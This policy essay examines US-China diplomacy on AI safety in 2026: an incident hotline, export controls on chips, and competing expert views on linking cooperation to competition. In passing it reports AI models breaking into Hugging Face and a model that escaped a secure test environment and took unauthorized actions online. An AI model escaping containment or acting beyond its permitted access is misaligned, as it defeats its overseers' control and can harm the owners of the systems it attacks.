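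Private experts can also raise a subject before the governments are ready to take it up. About two weeks before the Beijing summit in May, three Americans traveled to China to talk about loss of control over AI. According to *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they went as researchers and policy practitioners, not as US government representatives.

But these experts can't commit their governments to anything. A Chinese professor may agree that a danger is serious but be unable to get a single model tested. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement", even if it is modest at first.

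### AI developers as advisers

Singer wants the US government to work closely with the companies that build frontier AI. They know their own models best, and they can warn officials when a question about testing gets close to trade secrets or national security. Under his proposal, the companies would advise the American side but not negotiate with China themselves.

Singer notes that the companies also have their own interests. A company might call a testing method secret because sharing it would help a Chinese competitor, even if sharing it would also make everyone safer. It might also exaggerate how well its own tests work. Some companies have taken public positions on the issues in dispute. Anthropic's Amodei has asked for tighter chip controls. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel Peace Prize if they reached a deal on AI, which he thought would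 fit on one page.

The government could reduce this problem by consulting several companies and having its own specialists check what they say. CAISI, the government center that tested DeepSeek's models, seems well placed to do this.

### The incident channel

The US and China already have emergency phone lines. They announced a secure link between their presidents in April 1998 and agreed on one between their defense ministries in February 2008, according to War on the Rocks. But these lines help only if the other side answers. ChinaTalk notes that a call on the defense line did not get through in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States.

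The idea of a separate line for AI is at least two years old. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed one a few weeks after the Geneva talks. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists incidents that might call for it:

- An autonomous AI system malfunctions.
- Criminals or terrorists steal the weights of a frontier model, which then spread around the world.
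- Someone takes over an AI system and it attacks critical infrastructure in several countries.

Logogram argues that the existing lines fall short on speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. Lucy Luo likewise argued in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Hotline* (Carnegie) that a new line should fix the shortcomings of earlier ones and meet the demands of frontier AI.

If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had instead broken into a Chinese bank, Chinese security officials would have seen an attack coming from American servers. For a warning to help, OpenAI would first have had to notice what its models were doing and tell the US government. An American official would then have had to reach a Chinese official who understood the explanation and could persuade others that the attack was an accident.

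The Chinese side would also have had good reason to doubt the message, because a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same one. The Americans could have supported their account with records of what the models did, but those records might have revealed hacking techniques that Singer would want to withhold.

The September agreement settles almost none of this. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. The threshold matters because American AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of unexpected model behavior that month, according to an Axios report cited by Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*. Too low a threshold would fill the channel with trivial warnings,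 while one set too high might delay a warning until after the damage was done. The two governments' statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or how quickly anyone would have to reply.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, have a fairly detailed plan for filling these gaps. The two countries would first agree on what counts as an AI incident, then share information routinely, set procedures for warning each other, and review each incident afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Godek and Elmgren model the plan on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, and say that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them.

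In *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis. Officials who have met their counterparts several times are more likely to know whom to call and whether to believe the answer. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, but that mistrust and accusations of AI theft hinder it.

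### Prescott's criticism of the September summit

Jeffrey Prescott, also writing for Carnegie, thinks Trump and Xi wasted their chance in September, when the two governments and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action". Trump invited the heads of AI companies to a state dinner with Xi but not to negotiate safeguards. At about the same time, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models after one broke out of a secure test environment and took unauthorized actions on the internet.

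Prescott suspects that the hotline may be no more than an agreement between Bessent and the vice premier to take each other's calls. He cites a WIRED report that China had been noncommittal about anything more formal. The report was out of date when his article appeared on September 30, since China's State Council had confirmed the channel four days earlier. But he was right that the summit produced hardly any details.

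Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, took a more favorable view of the summit. He saw the working-level talks and crisis channels as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes him and also reports that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

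Prescott's most damaging point against Sheehan's approach is what Trump said about AI policy at home. Speaking to the UN General Assembly two days before the state dinner, Trump compared worries about AI safety to "hoaxes" and said the US would encourage AI, "not rein it in". After meeting Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Sheehan expects the most important decisions on safety to be made within each country. If neither government requires its developers to test for catastrophic risks, better testing methods will help only where companies choose to use them.

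## The objection that competition and cooperation cannot be separated

Singer and Sheehan expect China to work on AI safety because it fears some of the same disasters as the United States. In his May 2026 article, McGuire argued that Beijing is more afraid of falling further behind in AI. He accepts that a terrorist who made a biological weapon with AI could do catastrophic harm in both countries, and that the two governments will have to cooperate against such risks in the long run. But he doubts that China's leaders will put those risks first while they still hope to catch up.

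### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

A government with those priorities would treat safety talks as a chance to get technology. McGuire thinks Chinese officials did that in Geneva in 2024, when they complained about the chip controls. He adds that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on China's AI development.

McGuire, who worked on arms control at the State Department during Trump's first term, also expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI capabilities as a form of arms control. He writes that China has long refused substantive arms control measures with the United States and has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to the Americans contributed to the Soviet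 Union's decline.

Beall recalled in Townhall that he heard much the same in Beijing. When he told a Chinese counterpart that the Americans and Soviets had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

McGuire attributes part of the difference to the Cuban missile crisis, a kind of scare that China's leaders never had. Nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing substantial before 1962, but within about nine months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

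McGuire says that even if China signed an agreement on AI, the US could not verify it and China would probably break it. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School thinks a treaty on AI would be harder to write than one on nuclear weapons, because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is, whereas the same AI can be used for both harmless and harmful purposes.

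McGuire sees three ways to change China's attitude. The US could loosen the controls and hope that China behaves well once it has caught up. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten both sides, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Or, as he recommends, it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls and widening its lead as fast as possible. He thinks that if China were far behind and afraid of American AI, it would want to negotiate even if it could win only modest limits on American capabilities. He also thinks it would keep its promises for fear that the US would use its better models to catch it cheating.

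### Would a wider lead work?

In May 2026 McGuire estimated the American lead at eight months and wrote that much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He gave no calculation for the longer figures. They rest on his 2% estimate for Chinese chip output, a level that leaves China dependent on foreign chips. By early December, most estimates of the lead were shorter than his.

The research firm Rhodium Group has since estimated, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, that the US would have about 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of six times, if it stopped smuggling and unregulated remote access and withdrew the H200 licenses. After that, the American advantage depends mainly on Chinese chip factories. By 2030 it could be 17-fold if the factories struggle, or only fivefold if they do well. In the second case, these measures would give Washington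 a few years of leverage and then leave China closer than before.

Doubling the advantage in compute doesn't necessarily double the lead in months, either. Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the controls have slowed China only a bit. McGuire's answer, Mallaby told The Wire China, is that the chip shortage will hurt more as models need more compute, and also if American companies restrict access to their best models, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to copy a model's abilities by querying it millions of times. That is plausible, but the lead has not widened so far.

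The history McGuire cites also fits his second option better than his third. By his account, the Americans and Soviets began to agree after a crisis frightened both. Maximum pressure would frighten mainly China, whose leaders might respond by spending even more on AI. The plan also requires the United States to accept limits on its own AI when it is furthest ahead and has the least reason to accept them.

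### How far McGuire and the Carnegie authors disagree

McGuire accepts a dialogue limited to AI safety, excluding export controls, and thinks it could build relationships that help later negotiations. Singer and Sheehan want nearly the same dialogue, but disagree with him about whether shared interest is enough to make it useful. Sheehan, quoted by Thorbecke, expects "self-interest" to drive each country's decisions on safety, while McGuire thinks self-interest will lead China to try to catch up unless the US applies pressure.

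Some of McGuire's objections therefore do not apply to Sheehan's proposal. If American experts explain a better way to test whether a model can help with pathogens, and a Chinese laboratory uses it, Americans are safer even without verification. Cheating matters once a country has promised to hold back, so if the two countries ever had to slow down together, they would face the problems of trust and verification that McGuire describes.

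Mallaby raises a more awkward possibility for anyone relying on self-interest. Beijing might restrict a model with Mythos-like hacking skills at home, to keep Chinese networks stable, but let its developer release the weights abroad because damage to Western networks would suit it. China would then be reducing its own risk and adding to everyone else's. (It would be a risky plan for Beijing, since people in China could probably get hold of the weights too.)

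Other critics of chip sales make different arguments from McGuire's. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at the National Security Council, warned that exporting American hardware was "possibly decisive in the AI race", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Doshi's objection is to helping a competitor, and someone could share it while favoring safety talks.

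Anthropic defends the controls on safety grounds. Domino Theory reports that, in a May 2026 policy memo, the company predicted that if Chinese models caught up, AI companies in both countries would rush out products with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. On this view, the controls give American developers time to be careful, whether or not China negotiates.

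Bessent also told CNBC that month that he doubted the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were well ahead. But he was explaining why the talks were happening, and he did not say what part export controls played in keeping the US ahead.

McGuire, Anthropic and Bessent all see some place for engagement on safety. Mallaby says people in the US government insist they can't talk to China because it has no interest in safety, but he doesn't name them. The public argument is mostly about what should accompany the talks. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group thinks Anthropic's combination won't work. He wrote that publicly blaming China's progress on loopholes and illicit copying would make technical dialogue "harder, not easier".

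### Linkage in Beijing

Many in China suspect that AI safety is a pretext. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In a July speech, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control but also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about export controls.

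Sheehan's approach deals with this suspicion fairly well, because China would choose its own safety measures and would not have to accept American rules. A demand from Chinese officials for chips in return is different, and Sheehan would refuse it.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asked for much less. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that runs the Track II dialogue with Brookings, argued in September that cooperation should exist alongside competition. But Xiao wrote that cooperation needs a minimum of confidence, and that it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". The US could do that without lifting any controls. Xiao also criticized Beijing for not having publicly set out a clear agenda of its own.

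Yuyuan Tantian soon suggested one. After talking to people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, the account described three subjects for the November round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will the US and China Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?"):

- The two countries should agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report.
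- They should bring more countries into the discussion.

The list does not mention chips, but it is not an official agenda, and Chinese negotiators could still raise the controls during talks. Even so, the second item is close to what American specialists want from an incident channel, and the suggestion of consequences for silence goes further than anything in the September statements.

### Trading the controls for a deal

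Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2023 but changed his mind after an eight-day book tour of China in 2026. In roughly 30 conversations about AI, people kept bringing up safety before he did. He knows this is a small sample, and his Chinese translator warned him that the elite might be discussing safety, but the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything except accelerate.

Mallaby told The Wire China that he would not give up the controls unilaterally and that talks could begin while they were in place. But he said that he and the Chinese both see the controls as "an act of aggression", and he would consider loosening them as a "sweetener" for a safety pact. Under the pact he has in mind, each government would review AI models before release, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither country would release the weights of powerful models.

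Sheehan's worry about half-hearted concessions applies much less to the ban on releasing weights than to the reviews, which officials could easily turn into a formality. The bigger problem with Mallaby's bargain may be that it is hard to reverse. If China broke the pact after buying a few hundred thousand advanced chips, the US could stop further sales but could not get the chips back.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want a deal on the pace of frontier AI development. They argue that China will never accept one that leaves it permanently in second place, so the US should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling", instead of a reward, to win a deal that binds both countries.

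That is a challenge to McGuire as well as to Sheehan. McGuire wants a lead so wide that China would welcome limits, but if Goldstein and Salib are right, China would reject any limits that preserved the lead. Sheehan's parallel approach can't deliver a deal on pace. A promise China made under threat would be no more sincere than one it made in exchange for chips, but for a limit on pace, sincerity would matter less than whether the US could check compliance.

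### Two readings of Geneva

McGuire and Singer agree on what happened in Geneva, but McGuire sees it as proof of what Beijing wants from safety talks, while Singer sees a case of mismatched expectations.

One meeting isn't enough evidence to choose between these readings. Diplomats who handled relations with North America would have raised the controls anyway, and probably had little to say about testing AI models. A meeting with a delegation of Chinese technical experts would be better evidence. If they also talked mostly about chips, McGuire's reading would look much stronger.

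The talks of September 2026 don't provide that comparison. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides discussed AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Export controls are a normal topic in trade talks, so if a Chinese official raised them there, that would not show that China's interest in safety was insincere. But discussing AI in trade talks does make it harder to keep safety separate from export controls.

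### Humans in command of weapons

China has made at least one agreement on AI while US chip controls were in place. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). The US tightened the chip controls that year.

McGuire calls the agreement sensible but doesn't think it shows much about harder ones, which would constrain China's development of AI. He wrote in May that even among military uses, nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI anywhere else.

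That looked less certain six months later. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Bessent's position was much the same as Singer and Sheehan's, that the United States can compete with China on AI and cooperate with it at the same time.

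His description leaves the agreement's scope unclear, however. He spoke once of "any military decisions" and elsewhere only of "major" actions or operations. An army could also let AI find targets, rank them and plan the strike, have an officer approve the result, and still keep nearly all the advantages that McGuire thought neither side would give up. So the agreement extends the principle beyond nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that either country has given up a significant advantage.

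### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

The Carnegie argument faced its most direct test so far that same week. On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to American chips. Data centers abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Sellers also need a license to send the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a license.

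Rhodium Group calls this the administration's biggest move on technology controls since Trump returned to office, and says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. Bessent's department was therefore tightening the controls while he led the AI talks. It was also doing almost exactly what Xiao had asked governments to avoid.

Trump often threatens or punishes China's technology sector before meeting Xi, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), so the timing may have been a bargaining tactic. Domestic events could also explain it. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the Commerce Department was under pressure for acting slowly.

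Trump's explanation for the delay is some of the clearest evidence in this episode that Washington links chip controls to its wider relations with China. ABC News reports that he suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." Singer and Sheehan's approach depends on the American government not relaxing the controls to keep relations friendly. In this case, the government may have relaxed them for that reason without China offering any promise on safety.

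China protested on November 17. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion", said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it persisted. In these accounts, neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue.

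Two days later the summit went ahead in a friendly mood. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Rhodium Group notes that the US added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on November 23.

It is less clear what happened to the SI Dialogue. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. But on November 24, in its introduction to an article by Gilad Abiri on what the talks should cover next, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for November and did not say that it had taken place. The governments may have counted the leaders' discussion as the round, held one quietly, or delayed it. If they delayed it, the chip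 rule is one of several possible reasons.

### Why China kept talking

A new chip rule did not stop Xi from meeting Trump or, by Bessent's account, from reaching an agreement on military AI. That counts against the fear that tighter controls would quickly end all cooperation, a fear closer to Triolo's view than to McGuire's. McGuire writes that China has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, so he would expect it to keep attending talks, but he predicts that it won't accept meaningful limits.

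Xi also had reasons unrelated to AI to stay friendly. The trade truce ran only until January 10, 2027, the two governments were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. The countermeasures the Commerce Ministry threatened could still come.

The H200 also complicates the test. Trump had approved its sale to China five months before the Beijing summit, so the US had already loosened the controls when China agreed to resume talks. Someone who believes in linkage could say that the concession helped, though China seems to have made little use of it. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, but by November 20 Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips.

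If Beijing doesn't much want H200s, they probably didn't persuade it to negotiate, and offering them would be a weak incentive to join Mallaby's pact. Chinese developers may care more about renting newer chips in countries such as Malaysia, which would help explain the angry response to the November rule.

Above all, talking requires little of either country. China and the United States agreed to exchange views on AI risks without giving up any models or chips. A much harder test would be asking Beijing to stop a Chinese company from releasing the weights of its best hacking model while the chip controls stayed in place.
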